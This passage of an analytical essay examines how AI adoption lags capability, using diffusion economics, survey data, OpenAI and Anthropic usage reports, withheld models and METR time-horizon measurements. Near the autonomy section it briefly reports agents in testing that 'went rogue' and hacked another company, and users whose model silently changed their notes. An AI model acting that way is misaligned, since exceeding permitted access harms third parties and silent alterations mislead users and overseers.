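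The S-curve may depend on counting users instead of measuring use. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito concluded that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve when one measures how intensively people use them. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, they defined a country's lag as the number of years since the United States used a technology as intensively as that country does now.

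### Why productivity came later still

Widespread use doesn't guarantee a visible benefit. In the 1980s computers were common, but economists found little sign of faster productivity growth. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared this with the history of electric power. Around 1900, two decades after Edison's light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Productivity in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, about four decades after the first central power station opened.

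Part of the delay came from how factories first used electric motors. A steam engine had driven every machine through shafts and belts, so owners placed the machines that needed the most power close to it. According to an account on the History News Network, many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else as it was. Productivity barely improved. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, laid out the factory on one floor in the order of the work, and trained workers to make more decisions. Owners whose old buildings were still serviceable had little reason to hurry. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe the result as a new factory regime that economised on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

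David stressed in *Computer and Dynamo* that the transition from one regime to the next is contingent and depends on its own history, though people often quote the forty years as if they were fixed. A technology that does not require new buildings might make the transition much faster.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) explains why official statistics may at first show a productivity loss when firms adopt a general-purpose technology. The firms also have to redesign processes, retrain staff and develop new products, and national accounts record most of that effort as a cost and miss the asset it creates. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its processes for a year. Measured output falls to 90, but true output is still 100 if the new process is worth as much as what the ten would otherwise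 have made. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the real improvement is 20%. The paper estimates that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would put the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

Their account makes the absence of an effect hard to interpret. A firm building a valuable new process and a firm wasting its money both look unproductive for a while. Only their later results can distinguish them, and the theory doesn't predict how long that will take.

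"Diffusion lag" can thus mean the time until a product suits a particular user, until someone first uses it, until most firms have started using it, until those firms use it for most of the relevant work, until they have reorganized that work, or until the gains show up in statistics. The average railroad company took nine years to go from starting to use a new technology to using it for most of the relevant work.

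### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that each stage, from inventing an AI method to building applications with it and getting them adopted, has its own speed limit, so faster progress in methods doesn't necessarily speed up the other stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety limits how fast AI is adopted in high-stakes work. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals. It had performed well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the signals it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that the doctor already suspected an infection. Such errors are hard to find in a complex model, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected hospitals, courts and insurers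 to move slowly. They noted that simple statistical methods from decades ago were still the norm for many consequential predictions about people.

The example supports them less clearly than it seems. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the tool, so adoption had been quick, but the tool didn't work. The example shows why careful users should wait for evidence from their own patients. It also shows how an application that lacks an ability can look to outsiders like one that people are slow to trust.

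Self-driving cars show one limit on how fast applications can be developed. The cars must drive on real roads to encounter rare situations, but their makers can allow this only where the cars are already fairly safe. The makers therefore have to expand the cars' territory step by step, which takes years even with plenty of computing power. For adoption itself, Narayanan and Kapoor relied on the history of factory electrification and expected organisations to change at a similar pace.

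They also had recent evidence from an American survey in August 2024, which found that about 40% of adults had used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like. But the researchers estimated that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The first figure measures how many people have tried the technology and the second measures how heavily people use it at work, so the lag looks much shorter to a reader who knows only the first.

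### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

Many critics pointed out that software reaches people much faster than machines did. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million the following February. Almost all of them already owned a phone or a computer, so they didn't need new equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this objection. The 2024 survey had compared generative AI with the personal computer, which only 20% of people had adopted after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a computer was an expensive purchase, and that the comparison ignored how many hours people spent using either one.

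Each side is right about a different delay. Software has nearly eliminated the wait for a first trial, but it does little to speed up the reorganisation of work. Another difference from diesel locomotives helps the critics. Metcalfe notes that makers usually keep improving an invention while people adopt it. Railroads had to buy each better locomotive, whereas a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight for every existing user. Those users still have to notice the improvement and give the model harder work.

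AI might also speed up its own adoption by writing the code that connects it to a company's old databases and drafting training material for staff. In a December 2025 essay, the AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that an AI system as capable as a human worker would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a firm's documents and messages in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. Hiring a person is also risky, whereas a firm could copy an AI worker that had already proved itself. Since firms hire people all the time despite the risk, he reasoned, they would quickly take on such AI workers if they existed. Patel concluded that people who blame slow diffusion for AI's lack of economic impact are making excuses for the models' missing abilities.

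Earlier that year he had described the missing ability to learn from corrections. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, for instance by tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and found them mediocre and unable to improve. A human assistant who began equally badly would learn over several months, but a model starts each session much as it started the last.

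Griliches separated these two explanations in his 1957 study of hybrid corn, which distinguished the lag in availability from the lag in acceptance. In Patel's account, companies are like Alabama farmers before 1945, who were waiting for seed that would grow on their land. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, many companies are also like Kansas farmers, who had profitable seed but at first tried it on only one field. A firm may face both lags because AI methods, like the method of crossing corn, have to be developed into a separate product for each kind of job.

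Patel's inference has a weak step. Firms can hire people quickly partly because contracts, insurance, professional licences and courts already deal with people's mistakes. A hospital that hires a doctor knows who is responsible for a wrong dose. It may not know who is responsible when an equally good AI system makes the same mistake, and so would adopt the system more slowly. But Patel's argument is convincing for work that needs no licence and where mistakes do little harm, such as choosing podcast clips. Low use there is probably best explained by results that are not good enough.

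On Patel's podcast in February 2026, Dario Amodei described diffusion as a second exponential that follows the improvement of the models, very fast by historical standards but with real delays. He rejected both the view that diffusion is instant and the view that it is an excuse. He said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years. Individual programmers adopted Claude Code, the company's coding tool, long before large companies, which have to put new tools through legal, security and purchasing reviews and then roll them out to thousands of staff. Amodei is selling the product, and revenue measures what customers pay, which may differ from what they gain. But revenue would be unlikely to keep growing at that rate if the product lacked the essential abilities, so his figures are evidence against the strongest version of Patel's claim.

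Coding doesn't settle the matter, although people on every side cite it. Programmers adopted AI quickly once it could do more of their work, as Patel would expect. But they can also connect it to their own tools, and software tests catch many of its errors before they do harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits are weaker in coding than almost anywhere else.

Narayanan and Kapoor explained in a September 2025 guide to their essay that a "normal" technology can still transform society, as electricity did. That November, in the magazine *Asterisk*, they and several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid takeoff, listed points on which they agreed. They all accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. So the two camps disagree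 less about how fast organisations adopt tools than about how soon an AI system could manage without the organisations' help.

### What the surveys count

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in autumn 2025. The Bureau then changed the question to ask about use in any business function, which raised the share to about 18%, a larger increase than in the previous two years. A furniture maker whose accounts department drafts emails with a chatbot might well have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

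Under the new question, the share of firms using AI rose to about 22% over the following eight months. Assuming logistic growth with a ceiling of 100%, this rise implies a speed *b* of about 0.38 a year, compared with about 0.53 for the two years of growth under the old question. Hybrid corn spread at 0.51 in Alabama and twice that in Iowa. At 0.38, AI would take nearly 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of American firms.

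This is a rough description and a poor forecast. Rounding alone (18% might be 17.5% or 18.5%) puts the answer anywhere between nine and 16 years, and nobody knows the ceiling on adoption. Griliches later said that time is "essentially exogenous" in his curve, which means that use rises with the calendar whether or not the product improves. AI models have improved far more in three years than hybrid seed did. The comparison also overstates AI adoption in one respect, because the corn figures measure acreage, while the Census Bureau counts a firm that used AI once in two weeks the same as one that depends on it.

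Other surveys come closer to measuring depth of use. The researchers who conducted the 2024 survey of adults estimated that by August 2025 generative AI was used in 5.7% of working hours in the United States, although about 55% of adults had used it. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, reported on companies' use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling agents beyond a trial, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

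Brynjolfsson and his colleagues would expect rising use without higher reported profit from firms that are still paying for reorganisation. Patel would expect the same from firms that are scaling agents that aren't good enough. The pattern could also mean only that managers find it hard to trace profit to a particular tool. The 37% of respondents who reported "any" effect could include companies that had saved a few thousand dollars.

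To see how much the choice of measure matters, start the clock when OpenAI released ChatGPT and stop it when use reaches a tenth, the mark Griliches used for the start of adoption:

| Measure | When it reached 10% | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| The world's adults, using ChatGPT at least weekly | about mid-2025 | about 2 years 8 months |
| US firms, using AI to produce goods or services | autumn 2025 | nearly 3 years |
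| US firms, using AI in any business function | before November 2025 | less than 3 years |
| US working hours, with generative AI in use | after August 2025 | more than 2 years 9 months |

The first three look alike only because the 10% threshold is so low. None of the measures in the table had reached 50% by the latest figures given here, while the share of American adults who have ever tried generative AI had passed 50% within three years.

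The starting date matters as much. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020 would add about two and a half years to every lag in the table, and counting from invention, as Comin and Hobijn do, would add more. Griliches checked the starting date for each region against the date when hybrids beat the old seed in local trials. By that standard, a company whose main task AI could not do reliably until this spring has a lag of a few months, even if companies in other lines of business have been using chatbots since 2023.

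The ratio of ability to use is 2^(*L*/*d*), where *L* is the lag and *d* is the time ability takes to double, so an error in the lag can change the ratio a lot. If ability doubles every seven months, a one-year lag gives a ratio of about 3.3 and a three-year lag gives about 35. Here the lag is the time until people give AI tasks as demanding as the ones it could already do. None of these surveys asks how demanding the tasks are, so the lags they report can't be used as *L*.

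## 2025–2026: "overhang" comes to mean under-use

Economists who study diffusion ask how long people take to adopt a useful technology. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies began to call this delay an "overhang". Clark had used "capability overhang" in 2022 to mean abilities that nobody had found. The companies mostly meant abilities that they had demonstrated but their customers weren't using.

### From the builders of products to their users

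Altman used an early version of the phrase, "product overhang", to encourage people who build software. In a 2025 conversation with Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, he said the products people had worked out how to build were far behind what the models could do. Even without better models, he added, there was "a huge amount of new stuff to build", according to the transcript in The Singju Post.

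Boris Cherny had the same idea in mind when he created Claude Code. In Platformer's interview *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he described a product overhang as a model being "totally capable of doing" something that no product yet lets it do. When he joined Anthropic in September 2024, coding products mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. In a couple of days, Cherny built a rough program that ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. When he asked the model what music he was listening to, it wrote a short script, in a programming language he didn't know, to open his music player. Anthropic later released a version to its own staff, and 20% of its engineers began using it on the first day.

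A product overhang of this kind is partly an elicitation gap and partly a use gap. Cherny first had to show that the model could operate a computer, then give other people a convenient way to use that ability. A product can also reopen the gap when a better model arrives. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Product overhang* (2026), Cherny argued that most AI products were "hobbling" the newest models, for instance with instructions that made up for weaknesses the models no longer had. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, it deleted 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions. Engineers had to remove scaffolding here, whereas in the earlier examples of elicitation they raised a model's scores by adding it.

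In late 2025, the companies shifted their attention from the builders of AI to its users. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published in November, OpenAI wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search". At the end of December, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned of a "model overhang". *Microsoft CEO Nadella warns of AI 'model overhang' in 2026* (Chopra, 2025) quotes his explanation that "capability is outpacing our current ability to use it", which describes a use gap.

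Two other articles each interpreted the phrase differently. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* explained it as abilities that people will unlock later, through new ways of prompting, fine-tuning or better choices of task, which is mostly an elicitation gap. Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella flags model overhang risk in 2026* explained it as models improving faster than their real-world impact, which is a value gap.

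Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, presented a product plan for closing the overhang. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, she promised to turn ChatGPT into a "personal super-assistant" and to give businesses a shared foundation for running AI agents. She wrote that the company that turned research into useful products would lead in AI. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* summarized both companies' message as "AI models are more capable than the people using them".

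Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, drew a more cautious conclusion from the same idea. According to Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*, he told an audience in San Francisco in June 2026 that models could already do more than people used them for, and called this a "capability overhang". He didn't think better models would automatically speed up deployment. His example was particle physics, where a model can propose an experiment but a team of experts still has to run it on very expensive equipment. In software, he said, he could build a new prototype without any constraints, but most of what companies want has to fit into systems they already own. Scott expected these problems to remain as models improved, so in his account the overhang may last for years.

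Altman's statements also became more cautious. At a summit held by the equipment maker Cisco, according to a summary by Stellar Moments, he gave his impression that the gap between what AI could do and what people were using was bigger than at any earlier time, including the launch of ChatGPT. In August 2026 Calcalist quoted him as saying he had been wrong about the speed of disruption because "the economy just has so much inertia". He was grateful for the inertia, which he thought would make the transition smoother.

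### Three definitions in four days

Between 18 and 21 January 2026, OpenAI published three definitions of the overhang. *AI for self empowerment* described it as a gap in value, and *Ending the Capability Overhang* as a gap in use. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) described an overhang "between those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else". George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments.

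Each definition requires different evidence. Measuring a value gap requires knowing what people produce with and without AI. Measuring a use gap requires knowing what the best models could do in people's work and how much of that people ask for. Osborne's definition requires only records of how much each person uses the product, because it compares users with one another. If the heaviest users all cut back to the typical user's level, his overhang would disappear, even though people would be using less of what the models can do.

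OpenAI also switched between definitions within its report. After defining the overhang as the distance between ability and typical use, it wrote that the overhang "may even widen as some countries lead" and others fall behind. It also called the gap between typical and heavy users "a practical measure of the capability overhang". That measure makes some sense for people who do similar work. Heavy users show some of what the product can already do, so a typical user who could benefit from the same uses but hasn't adopted them has at least that much unused ability available. The measure doesn't apply to a subscriber who wants recipes and help with letters and has no need to analyse a spreadsheet.

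### What the factor of seven measures

OpenAI's headline figure counts reasoning tokens, the text that a model produces while working out its answer. The company calls them "thinking capabilities" and treats them as a sign of how deeply people use ChatGPT, since harder questions usually lead the model to reason for longer. It compared the median subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, with the subscriber at the 95th percentile of use. The heavier user used seven times as many reasoning tokens in total and almost three times as many per message. If both figures describe the same people, the heavy users also send about 2.4 times as many messages.

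OpenAI compared only Plus subscribers so that everyone in the sample had the same automatic access to reasoning models and tools. The sample leaves out free users, most of whom presumably use ChatGPT less, and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan, whom OpenAI describes as the most advanced users. It also leaves out anything customers can do only through the API. OpenAI therefore considers its figures conservative. They probably understate the inequality among all users, but that doesn't make them a conservative estimate of the gap between use and capability.

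In a footnote, OpenAI called its measure "an imperfect proxy because it doesn't accurately measure the true capability ceiling" of its tools. This is a serious limitation, because without the ceiling the ratio only describes how unequally people use the product. For example, if the median subscriber used 100 units of reasoning a month and the one at the 95th percentile used 700, the ratio would be 7 however much more the tools could do for either of them.

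| What changes | Median | 95th percentile | Ratio | Gap between ability and typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 700 | 7 | – |
| Everyone doubles their use | 200 | 1,400 | 7 | smaller |
| A much better model arrives and nobody changes habits | 100 | 700 | 7 | larger |
| Only the heaviest users do more | 100 | 1,400 | 14 | unchanged |
| One light user joins for every two existing subscribers | 45 | 550 | 12 | larger, though nobody has cut back |

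(For the last row, assume that the logarithm of use follows a bell curve and that each newcomer uses 20 units.) In the second and third rows, the gap changes but the ratio stays the same. In the fourth, the ratio doubles although the model and the typical user haven't changed. The ratio also depends on how long OpenAI has its models reason. If a new model could solve hard problems with half the reasoning, the heavy users' totals would fall, and the overhang would seem to shrink even if people kept asking for the same work.

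OpenAI argued that the true overhang was larger than sevenfold because its own employees use 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus subscriber, and more than five times as much per message. But this compares an average with a median, and a few very heavy users can raise the average well above the median. On the bell-curve assumption, a ratio of seven implies that the average Plus subscriber uses about twice as much as the median one, so OpenAI's employees would use about 7.5 times as much as the average subscriber. They also work at a company that develops AI and may have unusually many questions that need long reasoning. The 15-fold figure is too low in one respect, because it leaves out Codex, the company's coding tool, and the programming interface, which its engineers and researchers use most.

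The comparison between countries also has a sampling problem. Among more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, Plus subscribers in the leading countries used three times as much reasoning per person as those in the lagging ones. The highest averages were in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. OpenAI admitted that the sample was probably biased, because $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who pay it there may be more intensive users than the average resident. Subscribers in Pakistan may mostly be programmers and freelancers who rely on the product for their income, while some subscribers in rich countries may hardly use it. Osborne took the figures as evidence that advanced use is "not confined to wealthy nations". That is true among subscribers, but the figures don't show how much a typical Pakistani uses AI, and a country could move up the ranking by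 having fewer casual subscribers.

Other figures in the report come closer to measuring a use gap. Among people who use the company's Enterprise product every month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. They already have these tools, which their employers have paid for, but some may never handle data in their jobs. Among all users with accounts, the differences between countries were largest in coding, where people in Singapore sent more than three times as many messages each as people in a typical country. For information and creative media, the leading countries were only 46% ahead. A country with more programmers will have more coding messages per person even if people everywhere use AI equally well in their own jobs.

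The evidence on value is weaker. In a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, those who used more of ChatGPT's advanced features reported saving more time. But workers whose jobs suit AI would both use more features and save more time, so the correlation doesn't show what would happen if other workers copied them. The report also describes a Dutch doctor who estimates that ChatGPT saves her a third of her time. She has it draft replies to patients from national guidelines, then checks and personalises them. Such drafts may need very little reasoning, so a measure based on reasoning tokens could count her as a light user.

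### The interest of the seller

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic sell the products that they say people under-use, which gives them an incentive to say it, but heavier use doesn't always earn them more. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays the same $20 whether the model reasons a little or a lot. OpenAI noted that seven times the thinking takes seven times the computing power, so heavy users on a fixed price cost it more. OpenAI still gains when people who depend on ChatGPT keep their subscriptions or move to a more expensive plan, and when employers and governments buy access for everyone.

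The most direct sale is to governments. In the report that measured the overhang, OpenAI also offered governments a remedy, which included school programmes, training certificates, start-up support and projects in cybersecurity and disaster warning. Eleven countries already had partnerships under the programme. Osborne warned that without action a few countries would pull ahead in ways that "will be difficult to reverse". The warning could persuade a minister to sign a contract even if the measurements behind it show only that some people ask ChatGPT harder questions than others do.

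A seller's claim can be true, but customers may have good reasons for using a product lightly. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans asked what a large user base was worth if 80% of users came at most a couple of times a week. He thought OpenAI talked about a gap in use to avoid admitting that it lacked clear "product-market fit", a product that a large group of customers wants badly enough to keep using. In his view, people who can't think of a use for ChatGPT on an average day have judged it correctly, at least for their own lives.

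Some of Simo's readers had specific reasons of this kind. One wrote in the comments that the model had quietly changed notes for a novel, so that a war-weary population was now holding happy parades. Another would not use the models in a commercial service because they might soften an answer without any sign that they had done so. These are only a few complaints, but they come from people who had tried the product and found that it hindered them.

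A company could help settle which explanation is right by training a randomly chosen half of its staff and comparing their use with that of the rest. If people use the product little because they don't know what it can do, a few hours of good instruction should increase their use, and the increase should still be there months later. If the product doesn't suit their work, they should try the new functions and then return to their earlier level of use. OpenAI's figures don't show which is the case because they measure how much people use the product but not why.

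### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic introduced its term, "deployment overhang", in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents. The study used two sets of records. Those from Claude Code let the researchers follow whole sessions, but of only one product. Those from Anthropic's API covered many more kinds of agent, built by thousands of customers, but only as separate actions that the researchers could not join into sessions.

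For Claude Code, they measured the length of each turn, from when the model starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. One turn in 1,000 is that long or longer, so a programmer who starts 50 turns a day would see one about every 20 working days.

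Anthropic argued that better models could not fully explain the longer turns, because turn length rose smoothly instead of jumping with each model release. Power users were perhaps learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and the product itself was improving. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The researchers concluded that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice, which they called "a significant deployment overhang".

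The smooth rise is weaker evidence of unused ability than it seems. Anthropic improves Claude Code daily, and a better product lets the same model work for longer without help. That part of the rise would come from newly elicited ability rather than from ability that had gone unused. Users may also switch to a new model over several weeks, which would smooth out any jump. The tail grew by a factor of about 1.8 in a little over three months, or a doubling roughly every four months. METR's later estimate for the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete is about the same. If the two measures were comparable, the ratio of ability to use would have stayed constant among the most ambitious users.

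METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half of the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while Anthropic put the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code at about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the two numbers can't be compared directly. The first measures human working time, and the second measures the time the model spends. A model that finishes a job in 40 minutes that takes a person five hours would produce both numbers even if there were no overhang. METR also tests models with no user present and no consequences if they fail.

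After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggested two reasons: the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither reason involves the model's ability. If a change in who uses the product can shorten the longest turns, it could also have lengthened them in the autumn.

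The evidence that users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience has a similar weakness. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was more than 40%. Anthropic describes this as trust that builds up gradually. But the figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working with an agent would have left long before that, so some of the increase may reflect who stayed rather than what they learned. Anthropic adds that some users may simply have taken a while to change the default setting.

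Experienced users also interrupted the model more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggested that new users check each step in advance, so they rarely need to stop the model, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. It acknowledged that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct a mistake (32% of interruptions), and next most often because the model was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

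The model also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches. When a model asks which of two designs the user prefers, it may be unable to decide, which is a limit on its ability, or the decision may belong to the user. Neither is a sign that the user is holding the model back.

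Whether models can "handle" more autonomy also depends on what they do when they fail. Anthropic measured success by whether another copy of Claude judged the task complete, but an agent can complete a task and still do something the user would have forbidden. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents went rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents evidently had the skill to work unsupervised, but OpenAI couldn't safely let them. Scott rejected the aim of autonomy altogether, telling his audience that people will always oversee these systems and that "this notion of autonomy is a little bit of a pipe dream".

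Anthropic estimated that 73% of actions through its API had a person involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Spot checks showed that Claude, which made these classifications, sometimes reported a person where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are easy to catch. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, and Anthropic called it an open question whether other fields would develop as software has. A lawyer who reads everything an agent drafts may be giving it the right amount of autonomy.

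Anthropic later examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. Users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Use was deepening quickly, at least in software. Hours alone are not enough to tell whether the deployment overhang was shrinking, because the models were also improving.

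### Models that customers can't use

In 2026, some of the gap between what models could do and what customers did with them resulted from the developers' own decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, called it the company's most capable model to date, but Anthropic did not release it to the public. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, this was the first time a major developer had held back a system as too dangerous since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to the model for cybersecurity work, because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

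The length of a release gap depends on which users are counted. Anthropic's staff had the model first. Partner companies had used it for several weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* disputed which of these steps counted as a public deployment, because the company's safety policy tied a duty to publish to the date of such a deployment. None of these steps gave ordinary customers access, so for them the gap was still open in April.

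In June Anthropic released two versions of a successor, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that they are the same model, but that Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that limit what people can do with it. A release gap can therefore exist within a single set of weights. This gap is hard to measure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, from the same publisher, pointed out that a score without the safeguards describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them may change whenever Anthropic adjusts them. It suggested that evaluators should ask how much of a model's capability "its users actually receive".

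OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra. In September Axios reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities. A week later, in *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), named cybersecurity among the fields in which Astra was state of the art, though most of the customers she was addressing could not buy its full abilities in that field.

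Commentators do not seem to call this difference an "overhang", although it fits the word's older meaning better than slow adoption does. A developer with a finished system can make it available to millions of people whenever it chooses, as the owner of idle computers could load new software onto them. Customers could not get access sooner by training their staff. Altman told Axios that companies like his would have to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up with their models. If they slow releases more than development, the release gap will grow.

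A wide release gap also distorts measurements of under-use. Anthropic customers who use Fable 5 for everything it allows have no use gap with that product. But if their use were measured against Mythos 5, they would seem to be neglecting its ability to find weaknesses in software, which Anthropic does not let them use.

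## 2025–2026: tests of whether the unused ability is there

A use gap exists only if models can do work that people aren't giving them. Low use may mean that people are slow to adopt a real ability, or that benchmark scores overstate what models can do in actual work. Usage data fit either explanation, so when OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about an overhang in early 2026, both also cited test results.

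### One model, two time horizons

OpenAI and Anthropic both cited METR but gave very different figures for the length of task that AI models can complete. In January OpenAI wrote that frontier models could "reliably complete" tasks of about one minute in 2022 and could now do tasks that take experts more than 30 minutes. In February Anthropic used METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, at a 50% success rate. OpenAI named neither the model nor the success rate, but 30 minutes is close to what METR had measured for the best models of late 2025 at an 80% success rate.

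*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. METR calculates a horizon in four steps:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person.
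4. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate.

On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. If *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β log₂(*h*/*t*).

The two horizons imply that β is about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On this gently sloping curve, Opus 4.5 has a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour one and 33% on a 16-hour one.

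A company that gives the model tasks of about half an hour has no use gap at the 80% bar, but at the 50% bar it could give the model tasks ten times as long. This difference comes only from the choice of bar. A factor of 10.7 is about two years of progress if horizons double every seven months, and 14 months if they double every four. That is as large as many of the lags people hope to measure.

The appropriate success rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. A programmer whose automatic tests catch errors can let the model try again, so 50% may be good enough, but 80% would be too low for running a payroll. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% because doing so would require many more tasks, including very short ones. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which mainly shows that the curve can't be used to estimate performance on work that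 must be highly reliable.

A model with a 50% success rate can still be reliable on some tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. People who can recognise the tasks on which it always succeeds can hand those over with little risk, while people who can't have to treat the model as right half of the time and will sensibly use it less.

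Part of the tenfold difference may come from measurement error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people tends to push 80% horizons down and the most capable models' 50% horizons up. One approach suggested lowering the 50% horizons by about 30% and raising the 80% horizons by about 20%, which would give Opus 4.5 horizons of 3 hours 22 minutes and 32 minutes, a ratio of about six. METR stressed how uncertain these corrections are, and could not rule out reducing the 50% horizons by anywhere from 0 to 60%.

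Estimates of the longest horizons are also limited by a shortage of long tasks. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's data contained only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar material, even unintentionally. A commenter replied that the exponential trend also rests on six years of earlier measurements and on similar trends in other datasets. That evidence supports the trend but not the level of a particular model's horizon, and the size of a use gap depends on the level. For Opus 4.5, the original confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than 20.

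METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. But when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nobody can reliably calculate a use gap from time horizons for a model beyond that point, even with perfect records of how people use it.

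All of these figures describe self-contained software tasks that a program can grade. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Models also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that applied to a model with a software horizon of nearly five hours, it would manage about three to seven minutes of such work. An insurance clerk whose work is in an old program that can only be operated through the screen may therefore already be using all of the model's ability.

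### Professional work, judged by professionals

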